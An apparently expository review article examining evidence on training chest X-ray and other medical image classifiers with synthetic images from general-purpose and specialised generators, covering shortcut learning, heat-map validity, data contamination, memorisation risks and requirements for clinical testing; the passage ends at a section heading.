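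Later research found that classifiers also use signs of treatment as shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites a network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, so it was best at finding patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. The researchers' own tests of MedCLIP, a newer model trained on X-rays and reports, showed a smaller gap, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They still found signs of the shortcut when they attached small classifiers at 17 depths of the network. In the later layers, predictions were more confident for images with drains, even among patients without a collapsed lung. The drain labels were unreliable, since three of five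 images the researchers inspected contained an unlabeled drain.

### Whether generated images avoid shortcuts

In the 2025 study, Peng and colleagues suggest that imperfect synthetic images could teach a classifier the features of a disease "while avoiding shortcut learning". There is a good argument for this, since all 300 X-rays came from one generator and the prompts for the two groups differed by one word. The classifier therefore could not separate the groups by hospital or scanner, as a classifier could with X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

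But Nano Banana presumably learned what pneumonia looks like from real images, in which very ill patients often lie in bed with tubes and electrodes on their chests. If it draws these along with the disease, the classifier will learn to associate them with pneumonia too. Peng and colleagues warn of such "generator-induced biases" in the 2026 study.

Peng and colleagues' ultrasound experiments show how hard it is to know what a model learns from generated images. They asked Nano Banana for neck ultrasounds of people with different body mass indexes (BMI, weight relative to height) and showed an expert 50 pairs. The expert picked the image meant to show the higher BMI in 18 pairs, picked the wrong one in 16 and could not decide in the other 16. Yet adding such images to real training data slightly reduced a model's average error in predicting BMI, from 1.852 to 1.799. The researchers say they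 don't know whether the improvement came from features related to BMI or from something else in the images.

The tests on real X-rays rule out a quirk of Nano Banana's drawing as the main explanation for the pneumonia result, because a classifier that had learned only such a quirk would have scored near 0.5 on real patients. The classifier could still be using shortcuts that appear in both the generated images and real hospital X-rays. Zech and colleagues point out that a model relying on common medical practice, such as using portable scanners for the sickest patients, may work well at many hospitals and still be of little clinical use.

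The classifier may have treated the front-to-back view used for bedridden patients as a sign of pneumonia. That can't explain the AUROC of 0.792 on the Guangzhou images, which all have that view. It could have contributed to the 0.877 on the RSNA images, where front-to-back and back-to-front views are both common. Calculating the RSNA score separately for each view would show whether it did.

### The heat maps

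Peng and colleagues looked for shortcuts with Grad-CAM, a method that colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a classifier's score. It uses ResNet-50's final grid of 7 by 7 cells and 2,048 features. For each feature k, Grad-CAM first calculates how much the score s would change if the feature's value A_k were slightly higher, averaged over the 49 cells:

α_k = (1/49) Σ ∂s/∂A_k(i, j)

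It then adds up the features in each cell, weighted by these averages, and sets negative totals to zero:

M(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_k A_k(i, j))

The first sum runs over all cells and the second over all features. A program enlarges the resulting grid and lays it over the X-ray. Each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so the map can highlight a region of the lung but not a fine texture.

For the classifier trained on cropped images, the maps highlighted areas of consolidation in pneumonia cases and the borders of the heart and diaphragm in healthy ones. A radiologist would hope to see this, because fluid in the neighbouring lung blurs those borders. But the heart also looks larger when the beam comes from the front, and a classifier that used heart size to recognise bedridden patients could produce a similar map. Grad-CAM can't rule this out because it only shows where the useful features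 are.

Peng and colleagues present their maps as examples, without measuring how often the highlighted area matched the disease. The RSNA collection would allow this, because radiologists drew boxes around the suspicious areas.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured this for two networks trained on real X-rays from the NIH. For 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford, none of them pneumonia, they checked whether the brightest point of the map lay inside the area that radiologists had outlined. It did for 57.5% of the findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outlined area 88.8% of the time.

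They also tested whether a sensible-looking map means the prediction is right. For each map, they divided the chest's share of the highlighting by its share of the image, so an evenly spread map would score 1. When the convolutional network reported a disease, its typical score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether it was right or wrong. A false alarm usually arises from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the map looks plausible.

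The network's confidence predicted its errors better than the map score did. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were wrong. Among the more confident half, 42.1% were wrong, compared with 50.3% among the half whose highlighting was most concentrated on the chest. Adding the map score to a confidence-based error detector never improved its AUROC by more than 0.011.

The heat maps depend on what the network has learned, because they changed completely when Chapagai and colleagues replaced the final layer's weights with random ones. Heat maps can also expose a shortcut, as they did when Zech and colleagues found the metal tokens. They are much weaker evidence that a classifier isn't using a shortcut, especially one spread across the whole image, such as scanner noise. The maps in the two Nano Banana studies make it less likely that the classifier relied on something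 in a corner of the X-ray, but they can't show that it recognised pneumonia.

### The comparison with untrained ImageNet features

Peng and colleagues checked whether ResNet-50 could already separate healthy lungs from pneumonia after training on ordinary photographs, which would mean the generated X-rays had contributed little. They compared the K-means clusters from the fine-tuned networks with those from ImageNet features alone.

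Besides accuracy, they used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often the clusters and the labels agree on whether two images belong together. The index is corrected so that random grouping scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The network trained on cropped images did best on both measures in both collections. Fine-tuning on generated X-rays had therefore changed the features so that real healthy and sick patients were easier to separate.

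The clustering can't show which difference the network learned. If Nano Banana drew pneumonia patients lying in bed and the network learned to recognise that posture, the real X-rays would also form better clusters. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the ImageNet network, because K-means can miss signs of disease in that network's features. A fairer comparison would keep those features fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did with real X-rays, and train only the head on the 220 generated images. Any advantage of the fully fine-tuned network would then have to come from changes to the features.

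Peng and colleagues also plotted the features with UMAP, which reduces the many numbers describing each image to two and places similar images close together. The plots for the network trained on raw images and the ImageNet network looked different, but their clusters matched the labels about equally well, so a visible difference in such plots may have little to do with the disease.

### Editing X-rays to test another classifier

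A more direct test for a shortcut is to change one thing in an image and see whether the score changes. For the 2026 study, Peng and colleagues used Nano Banana to edit 100 normal and 100 pneumonia X-rays from the RSNA collection. They tested the edited images on Eva-x, a model already trained on chest X-rays. They kept its main network fixed and trained only its final classifier ten times, each time on 2,000 real X-rays from CheXpert.

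The researchers first removed letters, side markers and other annotations from all 200 images. The AUROC hardly changed, from 0.965 to 0.967, so Eva-x apparently didn't depend on visible markers. The model might still have used less visible differences between scanners, which this edit was not designed to remove.

Next, Peng and colleagues added a small calcified granuloma, a hard white spot that is usually a harmless scar from an old infection, to the normal X-rays only. The AUROC fell to 0.957, so about 430 of the 10,000 possible pairs were in the wrong order instead of 350. The average probability that Eva-x assigned to "normal" for these patients fell from 0.754 to 0.721. The effect is small but statistically significant, and they attribute it to the normal images looking more like pneumonia to the model.

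The granuloma may not be the only cause. The researchers edited only the normal images, so any other trace of Nano Banana's editing, such as smoother grain, was also present only in that group. Removing the markers doesn't rule this out, because the researchers edited both groups in that test, and a shift common to both would leave the ranking unchanged. They could check by having Nano Banana reproduce the normal X-rays without adding anything.

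Neither test gives direct evidence about the classifier trained on generated X-rays. Eva-x is a different network, was trained on many more chest X-rays and learned to recognise pneumonia from real patients' images. Either classifier could rely on a marker that the other ignores. Running the same edited images through the ten classifiers trained on Nano Banana's X-rays would show whether they rely on these markers, and would take little effort.

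The granuloma test would be particularly informative because the classifier may treat any unusual pale spot as a sign of disease. It was trained only on Nano Banana's images of healthy lungs and pneumonia, so nothing in its training required it to distinguish pneumonia from other abnormalities. *RoentMod* (2025), which describes another system for editing real chest X-rays, argues that models can learn to use one condition as a substitute for another that often occurs with it.

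### Whether the generator had seen the test images

Google has not disclosed which images it used to train Nano Banana. Peng and colleagues write in the 2026 study that public medical data "might have been included". They were discussing the drop in score on private eye photographs, but the same concern applies to the two public chest X-ray collections.

Contamination means that test images have influenced training. It could have happened here if Google trained Nano Banana on the RSNA images and the X-rays it generated contained information from them. The test images would then have influenced the classifier, even though nobody had put them into its training set.

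Direct copies of RSNA images could have raised the RSNA score only slightly. If all 220 training images were copies, half of them with pneumonia, they would appear in about 3% of the pairs used to compute the AUROC. Even if the classifier ranked all those pairs correctly, they would inflate its score of 0.877 by less than 0.004, assuming the copied images were of average difficulty.

A more serious possibility is that Nano Banana learned the general look of the collection, including the background differences that Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues found. If it reproduced them, the classifier could use them on all 14,863 test images. The control classifiers, trained on X-rays from Stanford, would not have this advantage, so contamination could make generated images look like better training data, relative to real ones, than they are. There is no direct evidence this happened. Most of Nano Banana's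 raw images extended well below the chest, which suggests it was not closely imitating the collection, but it could have learned the grain and contrast without the framing.

### Copies of real patients

Some generators reproduce their training images. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2024) trained a diffusion model on 10,000 chest X-rays and had it generate the same number. It found that 54.5% of the generated images were copies of training images, and 32.6% of the training images were copied at least once.

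To find copies, they trained a network to turn each X-ray into a short list of numbers that stays nearly the same when someone rotates or flips the image or changes its contrast. They then looked for generated images whose numbers closely matched those of a training image. They set the threshold for a match so that only 5% of the training images had an equally close match among real X-rays kept out of training, which makes 32.6% far more than coincidence would produce. Judged against a person's check of 100 pairs by eye, the method found 83.3% of the copies and correctly rejected 94.2% of the non-copies.

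Dar and colleagues found less copying when they used more training images, altered the images at random or made the model smaller, and more copying when they trained for longer. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that duplicates in the training data also encourage copying. Google presumably trained Nano Banana on vastly more than 10,000 images, which should reduce copying. But it is probably also a very large model, and well-known public X-rays appear repeatedly in papers, courses and websites.

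Whether a generator reproduces its training images also depends on the prompt. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (Dutt, 2025) studied a generator trained partly on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports in which a row of underscores replaces private details to protect patients. The prompts most strongly linked to memorisation contained these underscores. A generator normally starts from random noise and makes a different image each time, but with such a prompt it produced nearly the same X-ray whatever the noise, a sign that it was reproducing a training image. Removing the underscores or replacing them with random words made little difference.

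The prompt for the 300 chest X-rays contained nothing so specific, which makes copies less likely. Peng and colleagues could check for copies by comparing the 300 images with all 112,120 in ChestX-ray14, the source of the RSNA images. That takes about 34 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly once each image is converted to a short list of numbers. A match would be strong evidence of copying, but finding none would rule out copying only from the collections they searched.

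A hospital that types the prompt into Nano Banana sends Google no patient data, so any privacy risk would be to people whose X-rays Google may have used in training. If the model copied an X-ray that was already public and anonymous, the copy would reveal little new. Editing, however, requires the user to upload a real X-ray. Peng and colleagues edited public RSNA images, but a hospital that ran the same test on its own patients' X-rays would be sending them to an outside company.

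A model can also leak information without producing a copy. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's data tests whether a model was trained on it. Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London, describes a study in *Nature* that measured this risk for each patient. On average the models seemed safe, but for some patients the attacks were almost always right. Patients from underrepresented groups were more exposed, and larger models put more patients at high risk. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* reports that the study covered seven types of medical data, including a set of 377,110 chest X-rays.

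Ben Glocker of Imperial, one of the researchers, says that membership in the training data may reveal little about a person if the data cover a broad population, but it reveals much more if everyone in the data has the same disease. Nano Banana's training data are presumably very broad, so copied images seem a greater concern than membership alone.

### Real images at second hand

If Nano Banana learned pneumonia from real X-rays, training on those X-rays directly might work better. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, make this argument about generated images in general. It rests on a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let W be the way a disease really looks, D the images used to train the generator and S the images it produces. If everything in S that relates to W came through D, then

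I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is the amount of information that one variable contains about another. The generator can lose information about the disease but cannot add any.

Geng and colleagues tested the idea with Stable Diffusion, a generator whose training images are known. They fine-tuned an image-recognition model either on generated images or on real ones retrieved from the generator's training data. Training on 139,000 generated images raised accuracy at recognising types of aircraft from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Across five tasks, generated images never clearly beat retrieved ones, and they sometimes made the model worse. The researchers attribute these results partly to blur and similar defects and partly to wrong details, which matter when classes look alike.

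The inequality limits how much information the generated images contain, but a small classifier may still learn more easily from a few clear examples than from a huge, badly labelled archive. Geng and colleagues also cite a medical study in which generated images trained a better classifier than medical images retrieved from the general training data. But the researchers in that study had further trained the generator on real medical images, so it had information that the retrieved images lacked.

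Geng and colleagues make an exception for generators whose training data are unavailable, since nobody can retrieve the original images. Nano Banana's training data are unavailable, but anyone who wants to detect pneumonia can use public X-rays instead. The control in the 2026 study used them and scored higher on both test collections. The case for generated images is stronger for diseases with no public collection, but a generator has probably seen few examples of those diseases too. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) warn in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?* that generators often fail to learn rare diseases properly.

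## What other studies of synthetic medical images found

Chest X-rays are the most common medical images and pneumonia is a common disease, so Nano Banana had probably learned from many examples of both. In the 2026 study, Peng and colleagues also tried it on kidney stones, detached retinas and the arteries of the neck, for which it may have had fewer examples.

### Kidney stones on CT scans

For the kidney test, Nano Banana generated 300 cross-sectional CT images of the abdomen, half of them with stones. The team split and used these images much as they had the chest X-rays, but fine-tuned DenseNet-161, another standard network already trained on ImageNet, and ran the training five times instead of ten. As a control, they also trained on real CT images, drawing a new random sample for each run. The test images came from a different public collection, with 848 scans showing stones and 3,274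 normal ones.

Training on synthetic images gave an AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.749 for real ones. Peng and colleagues call the two comparable, but the intervals are very wide (0.600 to 0.823 and 0.602 to 0.897). Combining the intervals roughly, as for pneumonia, gives real images a 0.038 advantage, with an interval from about −0.15 to 0.22. Five runs were far too few to show which kind of image works better.

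Both scores are low for a condition that usually shows up clearly on CT. Image size may be the reason, although the researchers don't discuss it. A CT image typically covers about 40 cm, so after it is shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel is nearly 2 mm wide and a 5 mm stone is about three pixels across. A patch of pneumonia can fill a large part of a lung, so it is still easy to see after the same shrinking.

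### Detached retinas

In a retinal detachment, the light-sensitive layer comes away from the back of the eye. Peng and colleagues trained DenseNet-161 on generated photographs of healthy eyes and eyes with a detachment, again from a set of 300. They compared it with VisionFM, a large model built for eye images, which they had fine-tuned on real photographs. VisionFM is a strong competitor, but it differs in its network and earlier training as well as its training images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using generated images.

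| Test images | Detached | Healthy | AUROC, Nano Banana | AUROC, VisionFM | AUPR, Nano Banana | AUPR, VisionFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection | 125 | 1,024 | 0.963 | 0.937 | 0.836 | 0.823 |
| Private cohort | 30 | 111 | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.370 | 0.427 |

On the public photographs, a general-purpose generator and an ordinary network did about as well as the specialised model, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result is the best for synthetic-only training in either study.

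The private photographs come from the Human Phenotype Project, a health study of people aged 40 to 75. Both models scored about 0.3 lower on them than on the public ones, so contamination of Nano Banana's training data can't fully explain the drop unless VisionFM had also been trained on the public photographs.

The private images could be harder to classify if they show milder cases. People in a general health study may have subtler detachments than patients whom doctors photographed because of eye trouble. Heat maps for the classifier trained on generated photographs highlighted the detached area when it was obvious, but when it was subtle they highlighted the blood vessels and optic disc, as they did for healthy eyes.

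The private cohort is also very small, with only 30 detachments. A standard approximation puts the margin of error on the 0.663 at about 0.12 either way, just from which people were included. The published interval, 0.627 to 0.698, is much narrower and probably omits most of that uncertainty. The synthetic-only classifier has the higher AUROC and VisionFM the higher AUPR, but with so few cases, neither difference is good evidence that one model is better.

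Peng and colleagues also edited real eye photographs to test a version of VisionFM that recognises 39 conditions. Adding shadows barely changed its AUROC (0.994 to 0.992) but lowered its AUPR from 0.928 to 0.888. They also added a tessellated pattern, in which deeper blood vessels show through the retina. A mild pattern made little difference for most of the seven diseases they tried. A moderate one cut the model's average confidence in the correct diagnosis from 0.996 to 0.822 for central serous chorioretinopathy, a build-up of fluid under the retina. An eye specialist rated the edited photographs 4.21 out of 5 for plausibility, so such edits seem a practical way to find a model's weaknesses without collecting photographs from new patients.

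### Synthetic ultrasound images added to real ones

The ultrasound experiment added synthetic images to a large real collection. The task was to sort people into three age groups by how the carotid artery in the neck looked. Of the 8,915 real images, 5,484 showed people aged 45 to 59, so the younger and older groups were underrepresented. Peng and colleagues generated 120 images of people aged 40 to 44 and 120 of people aged 60 to 75, and added one or both sets to the 7,132 real training images.

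The mean AUROC was 0.719 with real images alone. All three additions raised it, and adding only the younger group raised it most, to 0.747. That is a surprisingly large gain from increasing the training set by 1.7%, and it is odd that adding both groups helped less than adding the younger group alone. Some of the gain may be luck. The intervals overlap (0.696 to 0.743 and 0.723 to 0.769), and the researchers picked the best of the three additions by its score on the test images. They also don't report repeating the training with different seeds, although they did so for chest X-rays and CT.

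To control for the size of the training set, they replaced 240 real images from the younger and older groups with 240 synthetic ones. The mean AUROC was 0.729, about the same as before. This suggests the synthetic images were roughly as useful as the real ones they replaced, but the set still contained more than 6,800 other real images, so even useless replacements might not have lowered the AUROC much.

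The team then applied the model to 633 people from another ultrasound collection, in Cyprus. For each person they calculated an index from the model's probabilities p for the three age groups:

index = 0 × p(44 or under) + 1 × p(45–59) + 2 × p(60 or over)

Among people of the same age and sex, the highest 10% of the model's scores indicated older-looking arteries and the lowest 10% indicated younger-looking ones, with 71 people in each group. BMI was significantly higher in the "older" group whether or not the model had trained on synthetic images. Blood glucose was significantly higher in that group only when the model had trained on them (p < 0.01, compared with p = 0.43 without synthetic images).

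Peng and colleagues take the glucose result as a sign that synthetic images helped the model learn more about vascular health. But one significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the two models differ significantly. The researchers also examined several other health measurements, which increases the chance that one of them will differ by luck. Testing the difference directly would be more convincing.

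Their BMI experiment suggests another way synthetic images can mislead. They generated 100 images of lean people and added them to the real training images. With the raw synthetic images, the average error for people with a BMI under 22 fell from 2.71 to 2.37, but for people over 25 it rose from 1.79 to 1.96, and the overall error did not change. The model may simply have learned to predict lower values for everyone. Cropped synthetic images slightly reduced the error in both groups.

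### What the experts objected to

The reviewers' complaints differed by type of image. In the CT images, they said some stones looked too round or artificial. Peng and colleagues used the expert's comments on the ten weakest images as editing instructions for Nano Banana, and the images' average plausibility score rose from 3.10 to 4.30 out of 5. They don't report training a classifier on the corrected images, so it is unclear whether better-looking stones would improve detection.

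Nano Banana made more serious errors with Doppler ultrasound. A Doppler image combines a greyscale picture of the artery with colours that show the blood flow and a graph of its speed. These have to agree, because blood speeds up where an artery narrows. Nano Banana drew each part convincingly, but the narrowing in the picture did not always match the colours or the speeds in the graph. The expert correctly identified which of four degrees of narrowing the image was meant to show in 65.3% of cases, and gave these images the lowest plausibility score in the study, 3.47.

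An image can look plausible but lack the feature the user asked for, which makes its label unreliable. Ultrasound images made for different BMIs scored 4.00 for plausibility, and those made for different ages scored 3.82. But the expert did little better than chance on the BMI pairs described earlier. On the age pairs, the expert chose an answer for 36 and got 24 right, leaving another 14 undecided.

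### Generators built for chest X-rays

Specialised generators are trained on real medical images. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) made RoentGen-v2 by fine-tuning the diffusion model Stable Diffusion on nearly 67,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. Each X-ray came with the patient's age, sex and race and the radiologist's summary. Users can therefore control far more than Peng and colleagues did with the word "pneumonia", and can request, for example, an X-ray of a 60-year-old woman with fluid around the left lung.

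Moroianu and colleagues used real summaries as prompts and varied the patients' sex, race and age. Other programs checked whether each image matched the requested patient, and the team discarded prompts that kept failing. This left 565,154 synthetic X-rays. They trained classifiers for a range of chest findings on these images, on about 66,000 real ones, or on both, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR and four collections from elsewhere. The scores are AUROCs averaged over the findings:

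| Training images | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66,000 real | 0.772 | 0.700 | 0.661 | 0.721 | 0.641 |
| 565,000 synthetic | 0.756 | 0.715 | about 0.71 | 0.753 | 0.635 |
| Both, mixed together | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.696 | 0.753 | 0.641 |
| Synthetic first, then real | 0.798 | 0.732 | 0.726 | 0.781 | 0.683 |

The synthetic-only figure for the NIH images is an estimate from the average gain of 2.1% that the researchers report for all five collections.

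Models trained only on synthetic X-rays did slightly worse than models trained on real ones when tested on X-rays from the Boston hospital, but better on three of the four outside collections. They needed at least 300,000 synthetic images, more than four for each real image, to match or beat the models trained on real X-rays on the outside collections. Peng and colleagues' comparison was stricter because it used equal numbers of synthetic and real images.

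Synthetic images can beat the real ones from which the generator learned, even though they can't contain more information about disease than the generator received. Possible reasons are that the generator had also trained on ordinary pictures and that the synthetic set had a more even mix of patients. The larger number of images may also have helped. None of the training methods repeated the real X-rays to reach the same total, and doing so removed the apparent benefit of generated images in the tuberculosis study mentioned earlier.

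The order of training mattered more than the mixture. Training on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards gave the highest score on every collection, with an average AUROC of 0.744, up from 0.699 for real images alone. The abstract's "6.5% accuracy increase" is a relative increase in AUROC. This order probably helps partly because training on real images last can correct what the network learned from the generator's mistakes.

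A second specialised generator, ChexGen, was trained on about 960,000 X-rays and their descriptions from eight public collections. In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025) mixed ChexGen's images with real ones from MIMIC-CXR. The average AUROC rose from 0.780 to 0.797 with as many synthetic as real images, and to 0.801 with twice as many, after which the benefit levelled off. Images from the original RoentGen raised it only to 0.785, a gain that could be due to chance, so the choice of generator matters.

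RadiT is larger still, with 1.3 billion weights and a collection of 1.2 million X-rays. *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports that three lung specialists did hardly better than chance at telling its images from real X-rays. The paper evaluates realism and editing but does not test classifiers trained on the images, so it is still unknown whether RadiT's realism makes its images more useful for training.

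Results from another team suggest that realism is a poor guide to how well synthetic images train a classifier. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) compared their own generator, CompDiff, with FairDiffusion and a RoentGen-v2 model they trained on the same data. Two radiologists rated the images for realism and for how well they matched the prompt, and the team trained classifiers on synthetic images alone.

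| Generator | Realism (1 to 5) | Agreement with prompt (−2 to 2) | AUROC of classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompDiff | 4.17 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | −0.05 | 0.69 |

FairDiffusion's images looked almost as real as CompDiff's and far more real than RoentGen-v2's, but a classifier trained on them did no better than one trained on RoentGen-v2's images. The classifiers' scores corresponded more closely to how well the images matched their prompts than to how real they looked. Three generators are too few to establish a rule, and the radiologists rated only images of patient groups that the generators had not seen in training. Still, the result fits the earlier argument that a missing opacity does more harm than an artificial-looking rib.

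### The wider record

The broadest evidence that synthetic-only training generally does worse than training on real images is the October 2026 review in *JMIR AI* by Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez. For segmentation, in which a program outlines an organ or a diseased area, the median change in the Dice coefficient was −10.2%. This coefficient compares the program's outline A with an expert's outline B:

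Dice = 2 × (area shared by A and B) / (area of A + area of B)

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the outlines don't overlap at all.

Adding synthetic images to real ones usually helped. The median AUROC rose by 4.0% and median accuracy by 4.3%, but the median Dice coefficient rose by only 1.2%. A classifier can learn from a patch of pneumonia in roughly the right place, but training a program to outline the patch also requires accurate edges.

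These medians probably make synthetic images look better than they are. Only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) had a low overall risk of bias, and researchers may be less likely to publish an experiment in which synthetic images made no difference. The studies varied so much that the reviewers did not pool their results statistically. Most used the older adversarial generators, and all appeared before the first Nano Banana study, so the review is a good guide to the field's record up to then but not to what the newest generators can do.

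A newer experiment on CT scans has a design much like that of Peng and colleagues. In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to detect blood clots in the lungs, ten times on synthetic images and ten times on real ones. Each training set had 38,000 images. On scans from the same collection as the generator's training images, the models trained only on synthetic images reached an AUROC of 0.862, and those trained on real images reached 0.872.

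The team then repeated the experiment with a collection from Stanford that the generator had not trained on. They used Stanford's labelled scans only to steer the generator towards images with or without clots. The gap grew to 0.056, with 0.872 for synthetic images and 0.928 for real ones. Even a generator trained on 200,000 chest CT images seems to lose useful detail when it imitates scans from a hospital outside its training data. Users of Nano Banana cannot tell how closely its training images resemble the ones they need.

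### Other general-purpose generators

Fewer studies have looked at products that anyone can use. *Prompt-guided synthetic data generation to mitigate domain shift in periapical lesion detection* (Özüdoğru and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to add diseased areas around the roots of teeth to healthy dental X-rays. A typical prompt named the tooth and gave the size of the diseased area and the sharpness of its edge. After a dental specialist checked the results, the study added 50 of them to a small set of real X-rays for training a detector.

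The detector had to draw a box around each lesion. It was scored by mean average precision, which counts a lesion as found only if the detector's box overlaps the expert's box closely enough. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.51 overall and from 0.30 to 0.39 for the smallest lesions, which the researchers had deliberately underrepresented in the real training images.

Most of that gain was possible without a general-purpose AI model. When clinicians outlined lesions on healthy X-rays and a simple program darkened and blurred the outlined areas, the detector scored 0.50 overall and 0.36 for small lesions. The scores for small lesions varied by about 0.06 between runs, so the two methods may be equally good. GPT-4o saved the clinicians from having to draw the outlines. It also succeeded where a new adversarial generator, trained on the available healthy X-rays, had failed by producing distorted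 jaws.

Shapiro, Valdman and colleagues, in *Diagnostic Concordance and Morphological Realism of Synthetic Dermatological Images*, tested whether Nano Banana 2 draws the disease it is asked for. The model generated 90 images covering 80 skin conditions, and three dermatologists each suggested three possible diagnoses for every image. Their suggestions included the intended disease or a similar-looking one in 83.3% of cases, and their first choice was exactly right in 63.0%.

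The dermatologists then saw a real photograph of the same disease for each of the 45 failures, and they gave a matching diagnosis in 84.4% of cases. Most of the failures seem to come from the synthetic images rather than the difficulty of the disease, although a second attempt with a new picture is also easier. Shapiro and colleagues did not train a classifier, but anyone training one on these images would have to expect roughly one image in six to be mislabelled or at least hard to recognise. That error rate might be tolerable for separating diseased from healthy skin but would be a serious problem for telling 80 diseases apart.

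### Where synthetic images help most

Synthetic images are most useful when real ones are scarce. Ji and colleagues compared a network trained first on ChexGen's synthetic X-rays with one that started from ImageNet, and fine-tuned both on real X-rays. With 1% of the real training images, the synthetic X-rays raised the AUROC from 0.591 to 0.786, slightly above the 0.781 that the ImageNet network reached with all the real images. With the full real set, the gain shrank to 0.037. Moroianu and colleagues similarly found that, after training on synthetic X-rays, their classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real ones to match the score from training on 66,000 real ones.

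The method uses more real images than such figures include. ChexGen had already been trained on MIMIC-CXR, which also supplied the prompts and labels for this experiment. A fairer test used a separate collection with 19 diseases. ChexGen's images raised the AUROC from 0.557 to 0.648 with one real example per disease, and from 0.678 to 0.716 with ten. The images still helped, but much less, and the benefit shrank quickly as real images were added.

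This scarcity also affects rare groups of patients. In Ibrahim and colleagues' training data, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 X-rays each. CompDiff learns age, sex and race separately and can generate X-rays for combinations it has never seen. The team used its images for training and also to estimate how well an existing classifier works for each group. For the nine rarest groups, estimates from synthetic images were off by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.074 for estimates from the few real test images. For the nine largest groups, real images gave better estimates, with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.038 for synthetic images.

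A generator can also produce fewer usable images for the groups that most need them. RoentGen-v2 produced about 156,000 acceptable X-rays each for White, Black and Hispanic patients but only about 98,000 for Asian patients, who were the least represented in its training data. Editing real X-rays is one way to reduce the problem, because most of each image then comes from a real patient. *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) added or removed findings in real X-rays to create combinations that were rare in its collection. Fine-tuning on these images gave better results than fine-tuning on images from an earlier method that redrew the whole chest.

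How well synthetic images work also depends on the task. They have done best where a classifier only has to tell a healthy image from one with a large, distinctive change, such as pneumonia in the RSNA test or an obvious retinal detachment. Results were weaker for small stones and exact outlines, and experts found the most faults where several parts of an image had to be consistent with each other. Peng and colleagues therefore tested Nano Banana's X-rays on a favourable task, but it is also one of the tasks where synthetic images are least needed, because real pneumonia X-rays are abundant.

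## What would be needed before such a detector could be used on patients

The classifier built by Peng and colleagues ranks X-rays, but a hospital needs one that supports a decision about a patient. Peng and colleagues write in their 2026 study that before a model trained on synthetic images is used clinically or submitted to a regulator, developers must test it on representative real patients and check the results in clinically relevant groups. The researchers have not done this for the pneumonia classifier.

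### A purpose, a threshold and enough patients

A developer would first have to decide what the detector is for. It could move suspicious X-rays to the front of a radiologist's queue, mark areas for a doctor to look at again, or clear normal X-rays without a doctor. If it only reorders the queue, the radiologist still reads every X-ray, so missing a pneumonia only delays the reading. But if it clears X-rays on its own, a doctor may never see the ones it wrongly clears. The threshold for a positive result depends on this choice.

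The developer must also set the threshold before the final test. The default of 0.5 would be a poor guess for a classifier whose calibration is doubtful. Choosing a better one requires labelled X-rays from real patients, separate from those used in the test.

The test itself needs many more. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a study needs about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s)/m²

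patients who have the disease. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of three percentage points, that is about 385 patients with pneumonia. If 5% of the people X-rayed have pneumonia, the study must include about 7,700 people to find them. For equal precision among children, when children are a tenth of the patients and catch pneumonia equally often, it would need about 77,000, unless the researchers recruit extra children.

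The RSNA test had more than enough cases, but Peng and colleagues left out patients with other abnormalities. A proper test uses consecutive patients, meaning everyone who has a chest X-ray during a given period, including people with heart failure, tumours and old scars.

Such a study still shows only whether the detector's answers are right. Developers often run a silent trial next, in which the software scores new X-rays as they arrive but doctors don't see the scores. This reveals practical faults, such as a scanner whose files the software misreads. A prospective study can then compare care with and without the detector, for example by switching it on in randomly chosen weeks, and count missed pneumonias, unnecessary antibiotics and extra CT scans. Even an accurate detector may change nothing if doctors have already started treatment because of fever and cough.

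### How products already on sale performed

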